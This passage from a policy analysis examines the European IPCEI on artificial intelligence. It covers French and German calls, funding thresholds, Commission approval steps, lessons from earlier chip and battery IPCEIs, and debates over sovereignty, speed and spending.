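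Thirteen states were involved in November 2025, according to *Bekanntmachung zur geplanten Förderung von innovativen Projekten* (2025), the first call for the project from Germany's economy ministry, the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie. On 3 July 2026, Austria's Federal Ministry of Innovation, Mobility and Infrastructure listed seventeen, not including Austria or Romania. Those two bring the total to the nineteen states of September.

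French news sites counted eighteen states when France opened its call on 28 July, and Xpert.Digital gave the same number a day later. But the German ministry had already counted nineteen in its funding guideline, *Bekanntmachung der Richtlinie zur Förderung von innovativen Vorhaben* (2026), published on 27 July. The nineteenth state had therefore probably joined before the French call opened. It is unclear whether Austria or Romania joined last.

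In September the nineteen states signed a manifesto for the project. Key4biz reports that they want an open "AI continuum" in which companies and infrastructure in different countries can work together. Unlike the 2025 description, the manifesto lists defence among the sectors that should benefit. It also links the project to the IPCEIs on cloud, computing infrastructure and semiconductors. The manifesto is a political commitment and does not award money to companies.

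### What makes the projects one project

The states require every project to cooperate across borders, both with projects doing similar work and with projects at other stages of the value chain. They describe the main research tasks as complementary and say all are necessary for the common goal.

For the imaginary sensor firm, this could mean a chain of four companies. A German company converts readings from different makes of machine into a common format. The French firm trains its model on the converted readings. A Dutch company writes the software that keeps the model up to date on factory computers, and an Italian manufacturer builds the result into its presses. Each company needs something another produces. If all four developed their own maintenance models and just met twice a year to compare notes, they would still have four separate national projects.

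The states also want a common technical framework for designing and training models, so that what a company learns from its own model can improve a model for its whole industry, and eventually a general one. Such close integration would be difficult because companies would have to agree on formats and interfaces before they knew which approach worked best, and manufacturers would have to let others benefit from models trained on their data.

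Five requirements apply across the whole chain: legal compliance, trust and resilience, security and safety, energy efficiency, and openness. Austria formally required applicants to show that their projects covered all five, at least implicitly. France does not appear to have done the same, so a French direct participant may first face questions about safety when it contributes to the European file.

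When the projects depend more closely on one another, the case for calling them one project is stronger, but a single failure can do more damage. For example, if the Dutch company drops out, the French model may still work in tests, but the Italian manufacturer will have no reliable way to update it in its customers' factories.

### Matchmaking

Matchmaking opened in Berlin on 10 March 2026. The German ministry said it was meant to work out the European project's overall concept and priorities, find suitable participants in the different states, and link their projects. Companies that attended could therefore influence what the project would contain, and a French company that first applied in July had missed that chance.

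The search for partners continued on an online platform run by the German coordinator. Such a platform makes it easy to find a company that needs industrial data, but is less useful for judging whether that company will share its own data in return.

French and German researchers had another channel, a dialogue on industrial AI that the French embassy in Berlin started in January 2025 with support from the French research institutions Inria and IMT and the German research organisation Fraunhofer. They presented the final report in Paris in April 2026, with proposals for sectors such as manufacturing, health and energy, and hoped to bring the results into the IPCEI-AI. The report came out a month after matchmaking opened, so it was probably more useful for refining projects than for deciding the overall design. It is unclear how much of it the states adopted.

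### Germany as coordinator and as funder

Germany leads the Design Group, in which the participating states prepare the project. As coordinator, it writes the joint application text. This gives German officials some influence over how the project's priorities are described, but they do not decide which companies France funds.

Germany is also choosing its own companies, but in a different order from France. Companies seeking direct status had to send the ministry a project outline of up to twenty pages by 21 January 2026. The ministry used these outlines to pick companies for matchmaking, after which those companies were to submit full applications. Germany was therefore working with known candidates for direct status by March, while France did not formally open its competition until late July.

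| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline of the winter round | 30 January 2026 | 21 January 2026 |
| Summer round | Direct participants and associated partners | Mainly groups of associated partners |
| Summer deadlines | 9 September 2026 | 21 August and 31 October 2026, 30 April 2027 |
| Minimum for a direct participant | €100 million | €50 million, with exceptions |
| Minimum for associated partners | €10 million per company, €4 million per public research body | Normally €20 million per group, set in the winter call |
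| Length of projects | No limit reported | Normally up to three years |

A German company with a €60 million project can therefore be a direct participant, while a French company with an identical project can only be an associated partner. Germany may also accept a project below €50 million if it is very important for the European project to function. Germany's lower threshold helps French associated partners, since it allows more direct participants and each associated partner probably needs a link to one.

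The ministry judges German outlines partly on jobs, the value they will later create in Germany, and whether small and medium-sized companies take part. It also asks for free open-source technology and wider benefits, particularly from direct participants. A French company that plans to keep its software closed may find that its German partner has promised to publish the part they develop together.

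Germany limits aid for associated partners to €25 million per company and project. The basic rate for experimental development is 25% of eligible costs, with additions for smaller companies and for cooperation or publication. In its winter call, the ministry offered an exceptional addition of 25 percentage points for cooperation across several states within the IPCEI-AI. The summer guideline has only the ordinary addition of 15 points, which a large company can also earn by working with a small German firm. On €10 million of eligible costs, a large company's maximum aid therefore fell from €5 million to €4 million, and it no longer gets more aid for working with a French partner than with a small German one.

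The size of the German budget is unclear. Bayern Innovativ's *BMWi launches AI initiative for industry* (2025), a notice from Bavaria's innovation agency, describes a European programme with over €1 billion in funding. Xpert.Digital gives that figure once for all participating states together and once for Germany alone. The figure fits better as Germany's share, since Krempl reports more than €10 billion for the whole project. If Germany does have over €1 billion, it could fund about sixteen direct participants at the average level of public funding in the 2023 cloud IPCEI, assuming none of the money went to associated partners.

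### Depending on partners that other governments choose

The risk that another government will reject a French company's partner grows with the number of partners the company needs. Suppose the sensor firm, as an associated partner, needs three foreign partners, and each candidate has a 70% chance of being selected by its own government. If the decisions are independent, the chance that three out of three candidates are selected is only 34%. With five candidates, the chance that at least three are selected rises to 84%. The decisions may not be independent, however, because one weak idea can cause several applications built around it to fail.

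The French sensor firm can lose its required link to a direct participant even after its partner has been selected. Germany allows companies to move between direct and associated status until the formal notification to the Commission. If the firm's only direct partner becomes an associated partner, the firm no longer has that link, even though the partner is still in the project and willing to cooperate.

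National governments may not make the final decision on associated partners either. Austria can propose its companies, but the Design Group decides with the coordination team whether to accept them. If the same applies to France, a French associated partner would have to convince both its own government and the other states.

The partners' schedules also have to fit together. Germany requires companies to wait for the grant decision before they start work or sign contracts for the project. A French company might be able to start earlier at its own risk, but that would not help much if it needed German data from the first month. And if the French project lasts five years and the German one three, the German partner's funding will run out while the French company still depends on that partner.

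However, late German selections could help French companies. Associated partners can apply in Germany until the end of April 2027, whether or not they took part in the winter round. Their aid does not need the Commission's individual approval. A French company that loses a German partner in December could therefore look for a replacement in the spring, if the Design Group accepts partners that late.

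### The approval files

The application consists of a joint text on the whole European project and four documents on each direct participant, according to the Direction générale des Entreprises.

| Document | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Umbrella text (*document chapeau*) | How the European project as a whole meets the conditions for an IPCEI |
| Project portfolio | The company's project in words, and how it meets the conditions |
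| Funding gap questionnaire | A spreadsheet with the business plan over the product's whole life, the eligible costs, the funding gap and the sources of money |
| Competition assessment | A spreadsheet with the sales and market shares of the company and its competitors |
| Environmental questionnaire | Answers showing that the aid is not an environmentally harmful subsidy |

Germany writes the umbrella text with contributions from the other states, the direct participants and the associated partners. The text has to explain why the companies belong together, so Germany cannot finish it until the governments have chosen them. If a company with an important role withdraws, Germany may have to rewrite part of that explanation, and other companies may have to change their own files.

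If each of the eleven states that plan to aid direct participants chose only five, the Commission would receive 220 individual documents as well as the umbrella text.

Each company's documents must also be consistent with one another. Suppose the large sensor project, which expects €25 million a year after running costs, has running costs of €15 million, so its sales are €40 million a year. If the competition assessment puts the European market at €80 million, the group is telling the Commission that it expects to take half the market, and officials will want to know what happens to the other suppliers.

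The group could avoid that question by forecasting lower sales, which would also increase its funding gap. Because low forecasts help the group in both spreadsheets, neither is a good check on the other. The project portfolio is a better check, because in it the group has to convince the Commission that its product will matter to European industry. A company that promises to change how factories work would have to explain why it forecasts only a handful of customers.

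Electricity will probably be the main issue for an AI company in the environmental questionnaire. A project that trains large models could point to efficient data centres or a method that needs fewer training runs. A developer that rents its computing power may not know how much energy its supplier uses, and would have to find out.

### From first drafts to the national grant

1. **Pre-notification.** The states evidently planned to send their draft files in several batches, since Austria's call mentions a "final pre-notification wave".
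2. **Questions.** Commission officials ask for missing evidence and challenge weak points, and the state returns with new drafts. The state is the applicant in this procedure, so a French company's answers go through the French government.
3. **Formal notification.** The state officially asks for approval. From the time the file is complete, the Commission has two months for its first examination. A further request for information can delay the start of that period.
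4. **Decision.** The Commission can approve the aid, or open an in-depth investigation if it has serious doubts. In the cloud IPCEI, it approved the aid from all seven states on the same day.
5. **National grant.** France completes its own decision and signs a contract with the company. Approval allows France to pay up to the agreed amount but does not oblige it to do so.

Most of the negotiation takes place in the first two steps. A state has little reason to notify a file formally while officials still have serious objections, because an in-depth investigation could take a year or more. The company may therefore spend months answering questions before the legal time limit starts.

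In its competition analysis, the Commission considers how the aid would affect competitors, suppliers and customers. It also examines whether the aid could create excess capacity, shut rivals out or give one company a dominant position, especially if that company shares little of its research.

The sensor group faces an obvious difficulty if a competitor in Poland has already developed a similar product with private money. The French aid could put that company at a disadvantage because it did not wait for a subsidy. The group would have a better case if it published its test data, licensed its method on fair terms and let customers move their readings to another supplier. The Polish company would still face a subsidised rival, but it would also benefit from the project.

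If the group already controlled much of the market for machine monitoring, those commitments would need to be stronger. A start-up with no sales threatens competition less, although market shares are hard to calculate for either one when the product is new. The result can depend heavily on whether officials define the market as AI for predicting breakdowns, all maintenance software, or all industrial software.

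### The Design Support Hub

The Commission set up the IPCEI Design Support Hub in April 2025, three months before the states finished the first version of the AI value chain description. It announced the hub at a meeting of the Joint European Forum. *New Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI)*, a note from the international law firm CMS, reports that the forum also discussed how to simplify IPCEIs, speed them up and add EU money to them.

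Through the hub, Commission staff help states design the project and prepare their notifications, according to the Commission's September 2026 statement, *La Comisión acoge con satisfacción el diseño del primer proyecto importante*. The aim is to make the files comply with EU rules from the start, so the Commission can deal with them faster.

This mostly means that the questions come up earlier. If the umbrella text does not explain why a telecoms project and a medical project belong together, it is much better for Germany to learn this while it can still change the design than after eleven states have submitted their companies' files. The states can also ask how to treat a cost that was unusual in earlier IPCEIs, such as rented computing power, and give all their companies the same answer.

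The hub can do little about problems that appear only in an individual company's figures. France closed its call only in September 2026, so its direct participants had little time to benefit from early advice on their own files. The hub also does not remove the legal steps. Even if its staff say that a draft looks sound, the Commission still has to take a decision that could survive a competitor's challenge in court.

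### What has happened since September 2026

The Commission welcomed the project's design on 16 September 2026, a week after the French deadline, and reported that eleven states would begin pre-notification that month. It had not approved the projects and said it would still assess whether they met its criteria.

The Commission did not name the eleven states, but France is almost certainly among them, because it had just held a call for direct participants. It would drop out only if it decided not to fund any of them.

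It is much less clear whether France kept to the schedule. Austria's call gave 30 September as the planned date of the last wave, only fifteen working days after the French deadline. France could have met that date by sending incomplete drafts and adding information later. Neither the French government nor the Commission appears to have confirmed that the French files arrived.

No approval was public by early December 2026, so French applicants have to plan without knowing how much aid they might receive or when. States normally hold these exchanges in private, and the last files were due little more than two months earlier, so the lack of an announcement is not a sign of trouble.

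According to Key4biz, the selected projects could start from the first quarter of 2027. Even a start at the end of that quarter would give the states and the Commission only six months from the last planned wave. If the Commission took its full two months after formal notification, the states would have to submit complete files by the end of January, leaving four months for all questions and corrections. France would also need its grant decisions ready to sign as soon as the approval came. That would be fast compared with earlier IPCEIs, so a company would be wise to have enough money to keep its engineers employed well beyond March.

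## What earlier projects delivered and what is said for and against this one

Earlier IPCEIs helped French companies bring new chips, sensors and batteries into production, but approval took far longer than the AI timetable allows. It is also hard to show how much of the work the companies would have done without the aid. The chip projects are the best guide because French and EU auditors have examined them closely.

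When the European Commission approves an IPCEI, it announces the maximum aid and the private investment it expects to follow. Its announcements for the projects on chips, batteries and cloud computing gave these figures:

| Project | Approved | States | Direct participants | Maximum aid | Expected private investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics | December 2018 | 4 | 29 | €1.75 billion | €6 billion |
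| Batteries | December 2019 | 7 | 17 | €3.2 billion | €5 billion |
| Batteries, second project | January 2021 | 12 | 42 | €2.9 billion | €9 billion |
| Microelectronics and communications | June 2023 | 14 | 56 | €8.1 billion | €13.7 billion |
| Cloud computing | December 2023 | 7 | 19 | €1.2 billion | €1.4 billion |

These figures are ceilings and forecasts, and it is difficult to find out what actually happened. The European Court of Auditors (2025) reviewed the EU's chip policy and found that the Commission did not know how much aid states had actually paid to individual projects in either chip IPCEI.

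### From the first national call to the first payment

The second chip IPCEI is the closest precedent for IPCEI-AI's timetable, because France also began it with a call for expressions of interest. The dates come from *Le soutien à la filière des semi-conducteurs* (2026), a review by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court.

| Step | Second chip IPCEI | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| First French round | October 2020 | December 2025 |
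| Pre-notification begins | February 2022 | September 2026, as planned |
| Commission approval | June 2023 | None public by early December 2026 |
| First French payments | End of March 2024 | Projects could start in early 2027 |

The AI project has moved faster than the chip project so far, with nine months between the first French round and the planned start of pre-notification, compared with sixteen for chips. But the chip project then needed another sixteen months for approval and nine more before France paid anyone. At that pace, the Commission would approve the AI project in January 2028 and French companies would receive their first payments that October.

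The first chip IPCEI was slower still. The states and the Commission took two years and three months to design and approve it, and French companies waited about three years between submitting a project and signing a contract. Some partners had three years or less for research they had planned to do in four or five, which made it harder for laboratories to recruit doctoral students. One partner spent money before its contract was ready and lost part of its aid for that year.

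The delays hurt small participants most. According to the IGF, the French finance ministry's inspectorate, large companies could start work as soon as the Commission approved the project, while laboratories and small firms waited for their aid before hiring. By December 2024 the state had paid the lead companies 94% of their aid and the smaller partners 64%.

Delays in the second chip project also continued after approval. By mid-2025, two years after the Commission's decision, France had paid €384 million of the €1.1 billion it had planned. Most of the indirect partners started a year late, partly because of slow contracting. Projects on power chips for cars fell one to two years behind as European carmakers lost sales to Chinese competitors. A faster procedure would not have prevented that delay.

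### What the French chip companies built

France carried out its part of the first chip IPCEI through the Nano 2022 programme. Six industrial companies led the projects, together with CEA-Leti, a public electronics laboratory in Grenoble.

Several of them developed new products as a result. Soitec developed wafers of silicon carbide, a material that handles high voltages well, in three to four years, about half the usual time, and opened a factory for them near Grenoble in 2023. Murata's French subsidiary in Caen makes miniature capacitors that are now in half of all pacemakers, and it opened a €60 million production line in 2024. Lynred worked on infrared sensors that let a car detect a pedestrian in the dark and brake. STMicroelectronics, the largest of the six, added AI functions to its microcontrollers, the small chips that control machines and appliances.

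The IGF counted 1,486 patents and 1,062 scientific articles from the programme. It also examined 66 products developed jointly by companies and public laboratories, and found that work had stopped on only six. Products' average technological maturity rose from 3.5 to 6.9 on a nine-point scale, roughly from a laboratory experiment to a working prototype in real conditions. IPCEI aid is meant to cover this stage, so the programme achieved its technical purpose.

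The results for employment are weaker. The government announced that Nano 2022 would create or preserve 4,000 direct jobs but did not write that number into the contracts. The DGE later counted at least 1,795 jobs a year at the lead companies, excluding their suppliers. Applicants to the AI call also had to supply job forecasts. If France treats these as it treated the chip forecasts, they will help companies get selected but have little effect afterwards.

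### Batteries and cloud computing

The Commission approved the first battery IPCEI, which involved seven states including France, on 9 December 2019 (Lexxion, *An Important (and so far, Unique) Project of Common European Interest*). The main French result is ACC, a battery company founded by the carmaker PSA and the battery maker Saft. It opened a factory in northern France in May 2023, three and a half years after the approval. A year later it paused work on two more factories, in Germany and Italy, when demand for electric cars grew more slowly than it had expected.

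Public money could help ACC develop a battery and build a production line, but it could not make drivers buy electric cars. An AI developer could also struggle to find customers if manufacturers decide that a cheaper American product is good enough.

No official evaluation of the cloud project's results appears to be public yet. France's share was small, and one Italian participant started work only in May 2025, seventeen months after the project's approval.

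### Would the companies have done the work anyway?

The revenue of the six companies that led Nano 2022 was 86% higher in 2022 than in 2017, while worldwide chip sales rose by 39%. The aid may have contributed to this growth, but the companies' finances were already improving before the programme began, and a global shortage then raised demand for chips. To measure the aid's effect, an evaluator has to estimate how the same companies would have fared without it.

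In a 2022 interim evaluation, the consultancy Deloitte and others reported that the lead companies invested €4.60 for every euro of aid. The evaluators acknowledged that this did not show that the aid caused the investment. The ratio would be the same if a company had already decided to spend €4.60 on a project before receiving a euro from the state.

The usual solution is to compare aided companies with similar ones that received nothing. That was impossible because Nano 2022 had supported every French company whose main business was making chips. The IGF therefore used the *synthetic control* method. For each aided company, it constructed a comparison company by combining real companies from industries without a support plan of their own, choosing the mix to resemble the aided company before the programme. If the two then diverged, the aid might be the reason.

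The inspectors compared what each company and its twin paid their research engineers, because they had no consistent long-term figures for total research spending. They then made the same comparison for companies that had received no aid. They counted an effect as significant only if the gap was clearly larger than the gaps that appeared by chance among those companies.

The six lead companies consist of twelve legal entities, and the inspectors could build a reliable twin for only six of these entities. Four of the six showed no significant effect. One of the smaller entities spent about 30% more on research salaries than it would have without the programme, and another spent less than its twin. The inspectors could not rule out that the companies would have paid for the research themselves.

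This is the best evidence on whether IPCEI aid changed what French companies did, and it is discouraging, but it has serious limits. With only six entities, the test could easily miss a real but moderate effect. STMicroelectronics had received aid under every Nano programme since 2002, so there was no period without aid to use for comparison. Engineers' salaries are also a poor measure of first industrial deployment, where companies spend heavily on equipment and where IPCEI aid goes further than ordinary research aid. The test also could not measure what other European firms gained from the projects.

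Academic studies of IPCEIs do not settle the question. Much of the work relies on documents and interviews, which help explain how governments ran the projects but cannot show what the companies would otherwise have done.

France could make the AI project easier to evaluate by keeping the files of rejected companies, especially those that narrowly missed selection, so that an evaluator could later compare them with the winners. The inspectors of Nano 2022 had no such comparison group because they did not learn of any refused project. The government had also assessed the Nano 2022 proposals without outside scientific experts. The AI call has a jury, which should make selection stricter.

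### The French review of €8.7 billion in chip aid

The Cour des comptes counted €8.7 billion in planned public aid to the French chip industry between 2018 and 2025, both within and outside the IPCEIs. Companies and laboratories had received €5 billion of it. The €8.7 billion includes research tax credits but excludes the state's shareholdings. About €7.7 billion came from the French state, and most of the rest from the EU.

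Nobody in government had this total, so the auditors assembled it from national and local accounts with the help of a data scientist. They also interviewed about sixty officials and company representatives. Their work shows where the money went and how the state supervised it, but they did not run their own test of what effect the money had.

A third of the money was for Liberty, a factory that STMicroelectronics and the American company GlobalFoundries were to build together in Crolles, near Grenoble. Liberty is not part of an IPCEI, but it shows the risk in any project whose members depend on one another. France promised the two companies €2.9 billion in separate grants. By November 2025 GlobalFoundries had invested nothing in the site, although it had announced large investments in the United States and Germany. France had paid GlobalFoundries nothing, so the public money was safe, but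 the plan to double French chip production by 2028 depended on both companies.

Germany protected itself better when it funded a chip factory that had four investors. It signed with a single company that the four had created for the purpose, so it could make its aid conditional on the whole factory. A joint company would be excessive for most AI projects, but a French ministry could still tie part of a company's aid to a result the company must achieve with its foreign partners, such as a model that works in an Italian machine.

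The auditors also criticised the state for rarely asking for its money back. France gave almost all of the chip aid as grants, and the auditors recommend repayable advances from 2026 onwards. The second chip IPCEI has a claw-back for companies that receive more than €50 million, but it takes effect only from 2028, so it is still untested. Officials checked whether companies met technical milestones but did not routinely track sales of the new products, which will make it hard for the state to claim a share of the profit.

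### Dependence on foreign models

The main argument for the IPCEI-AI is that European companies rely on AI models that a foreign government can take away. This happened on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare. The models became available again on 1 July.

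A nineteen-day interruption is more disruptive for a manufacturer whose machines stop when the software fails than for someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters. If the imaginary sensor firm had built its breakdown warnings on one of those models, its customers would have had to go back to manual inspections or run their presses without warnings.

European leaders now make this argument openly. At a summit in Paris in early December, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the United States and China had both restricted access to leading technology over the past year. She wanted investment to go where the risk of dependence was greatest, the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare reported. Eight companies, including Mistral AI, Airbus and Siemens, signed a pledge there with six national leaders to speed up AI development in Europe.

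A sceptic could reply that the sensor firm has cheaper forms of insurance. It could write its software to switch between two suppliers, and it could keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights, which no government can withdraw from the firm's own computers. Both are sensible, and neither needs a €10 billion programme. But two American suppliers could fall under the same order, and the best downloadable models come from China, so the firm would still depend on foreign developers for every improvement.

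A harder objection is that European models would still run on foreign hardware. The Cour des comptes notes that the EU makes about 7% of the world's chips and almost none of the most advanced ones. The US government could therefore slow a European developer by restricting chips instead of models. This would hurt a company that trains ever larger general models much more than one that has already installed a small specialised model in its customers' factories, because the installed model would keep running on the computers already there.

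The sovereignty argument is therefore strongest for specialised models in work that cannot be interrupted, and weaker for a European rival to the leading chatbots. France would still need a way to tell whether it was becoming less dependent. The auditors found that it could not measure its progress in the chip industry because it has no map of national production by type of chip. For AI, it could start by asking operators of power grids, hospitals and factories how long they could keep working if they suddenly lost access to their foreign models.

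France's 2027 presidential election also creates a political risk. Candidates already disagree about how to achieve technological sovereignty and what part Europe should play, according to Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026). The first projects are planned to start close to the election, so a new government could take office after companies have been selected but before they have been paid.

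### Slow approval in a fast field

The DGE first presented the scheme on 10 December 2025, and a start in the first quarter of 2027 would come 13 to 16 months later. AI changed a great deal over a similar period. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

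A company that designed its project in the winter of 2025 therefore did so when AI agents failed at almost all such work. If it planned to spend three years teaching an agent to prepare technical drawings, it may now be able to buy much of that ability. This assumes that the project starts on time. If the AI project took as long as the second chip IPCEI to get from the first French round to approval, it would be approved in August 2028, 32 months after its first round.

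Supporters can answer that much of what the project would pay for goes out of date more slowly than a model. Readings from hundreds of ageing presses will still be useful in 2029, as will a fair method for testing breakdown warnings. A better general model may even make the sensor firm's work easier. This argument applies well to companies whose advantage lies in data or access to machines, but much less to a developer of general models, whose product competes directly with rapidly improving models.

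The rules on changing a project could matter as much as the date of approval. In the second chip IPCEI, a company that wants to make a major change to its technical plan needs a new review by France and sometimes by the Commission. The DGE complains that this keeps companies from adapting to a difficult market. An AI company will probably want to change its plan every year, so it would be wise to promise a level of performance, such as reliable warnings within two weeks, rather than a particular model or training method.

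France and other states have pressed the Commission for faster procedures, and the Design Support Hub is one attempt to provide them. The second chip project moved faster than the first. But the auditors report that companies in China receive public support in less than a year, which is faster than even the official timetable for the AI project.

### Small sums beside American spending

Alliancy points out that American leaders are investing tens of billions of dollars in computing infrastructure while Europe works through its approvals. Krempl puts the IPCEI-AI's total at more than €10 billion, which has to cover all the participating states for several years. Over five years, that would be about €2 billion a year for everything from data tools to telecoms.

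The EU's experience with chips suggests that even larger sums may not change Europe's position much. Its 2023 Chips Act announced €43 billion of mostly public investment and aimed for 20% of the world market by 2030. According to EUbusiness, the Commission forecasts that Europe's share will rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7%. The chip companies and officials that EU auditors interviewed saw the 20% target as an aspiration.

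The project makes more sense if it does not try to match American spending. Nano 2022 is an encouraging example, because France used it to support specialities such as car sensors and power chips rather than compete to make the smallest chips. French chip companies increased their revenue by 46% between 2018 and 2024, compared with 35% for the industry worldwide. The aid may not have caused this growth, but companies can evidently grow without leading the most expensive part of a market. A model that predicts breakdowns needs far less computing than a leading general model, so €100 million can fund a lot of this work.

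Governments risk spreading the money across all eight French fields and many more companies than they can properly fund, especially if they want visible winners in every region.

### Paperwork and company size

STMicroelectronics received 44% of the Nano 2022 grants and CEA-Leti received 35%. France had chosen to favour companies with large industrial projects because these seemed most likely to create jobs. The Cour des comptes found that this choice excluded many small and medium-sized firms from both chip IPCEIs, and that the amount of paperwork put off others.

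IPCEI files are also expensive for the state. It pays Bpifrance a flat €55,100 to assess an IPCEI project with less than €30 million of aid and prepare its contract. The fee is €14,900 for an ordinary project under one of France 2030's sector strategies. Bpifrance says even the higher fees do not cover its costs.

The finance inspectors found only one clear increase in research, at one of the smaller companies. A single case proves little, but aid plausibly changes more at a company that is short of cash than at a group that can finance its own research. If so, the paperwork is excluding some of the companies where aid would make the most difference. The inspectors recommend easing the funding-gap analysis and technical milestones for young companies.

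The AI call is more open to associated partners than the chip projects were, with a lower threshold and simpler rules. The DGE also wants small and medium-sized companies to be exempt from individual notification, and the states are discussing a simpler funding-gap model. These changes would help, but a small company can still miss out on funding if the government runs short of money. France had planned a separate funding window for small firms in its current electronics strategy but cancelled it in early 2024, when it cut the France 2030 budget.

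### An advantage for richer states

Because each state pays its own companies, an IPCEI can give a firm in a wealthy country an advantage over an equally good firm in a poorer neighbouring country. In the second chip IPCEI, German companies were entitled to €4.5 billion, 55% of all the aid. Germany, France and Italy together accounted for about 80%, leaving some €1.6 billion for the other eleven states.

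France was less generous than its size might suggest.

| State | Project costs | Maximum aid | Aid as a share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €9.3 billion | €4.5 billion | 48% |
| Italy | €2.3 billion | €1.0 billion | 43% |
| France | €3.5 billion | €1.0 billion | 29% |

Some of the difference may come from the kinds of project each country chose, but a French AI company may still receive less than a German partner doing similar work. France also tends to negotiate IPCEIs before it knows how much money it has for them, as the auditors observed about chips, so its companies may learn late that the budget is smaller than they had hoped.

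Defenders of IPCEIs argue that poorer states benefit from the shared results, and that without IPCEIs each government would subsidise its own champions with no common project. The first point depends on spillovers that nobody has measured well. The second is stronger, although IPCEIs have not stopped governments from competing. The French auditors found that each state still pursued its own plans for chip factories, which encouraged states to outbid one another for investors.

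EU money could reduce the imbalance. The Commission has proposed that a new European Competitiveness Fund top up national aid for IPCEIs. The European Court of Auditors (2026) welcomed the idea, having found earlier that IPCEIs had difficulty getting public funding. But it asked how the Commission would treat companies equally and limit the effect on competition. The fund would be part of the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028, too late for the first AI projects.

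### Overlap with other schemes

Alliancy also warns that Europe keeps adding AI initiatives without producing leading companies. These initiatives include the planned AI gigafactories. France is bidding for one and has promised to buy €100 million of computing capacity from the operator if its bid succeeds, according to Alliancy's *La France candidate pour accueillir une AI Gigafactory soutenue par l'Union européenne*. That capacity would go to public bodies such as hospitals and research institutes from 2027.

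The gigafactories and the IPCEI-AI serve different purposes and could support each other. A public laboratory might train a model on the purchased gigafactory capacity, then improve it with a company in the IPCEI-AI. The IPCEI-AI overlaps more with the new chip IPCEI, which has AI as one of its three main themes. The French auditors want the government to coordinate the two IPCEIs carefully.

In practice, officials lose track of the total public funding that projects receive. In Nano 2022, sixteen projects also won money from European research partnerships. The DGE and the General Secretariat for Investment did not know what share of the costs public money had ultimately covered, and they had no overview of what regions and cities had paid. The state cannot easily enforce the EU limit on combined aid if it knows only its own contribution. The European Court of Auditors says it is still unclear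 how the Commission would get complete information on funding under the new fund.

France could require every AI participant to report all its public funding, including discounted computing, in one place. Companies must already list their funding sources in the funding-gap file, so an annual update would add little work.

France could also wait for results before starting the next programme. In April 2026 the French auditors called for an interim review of the electronics strategy, including the second chip IPCEI, to help decide whether France should join a third. They expected the review by the second half of the year. France opened its call for the third chip IPCEI on 16 July.
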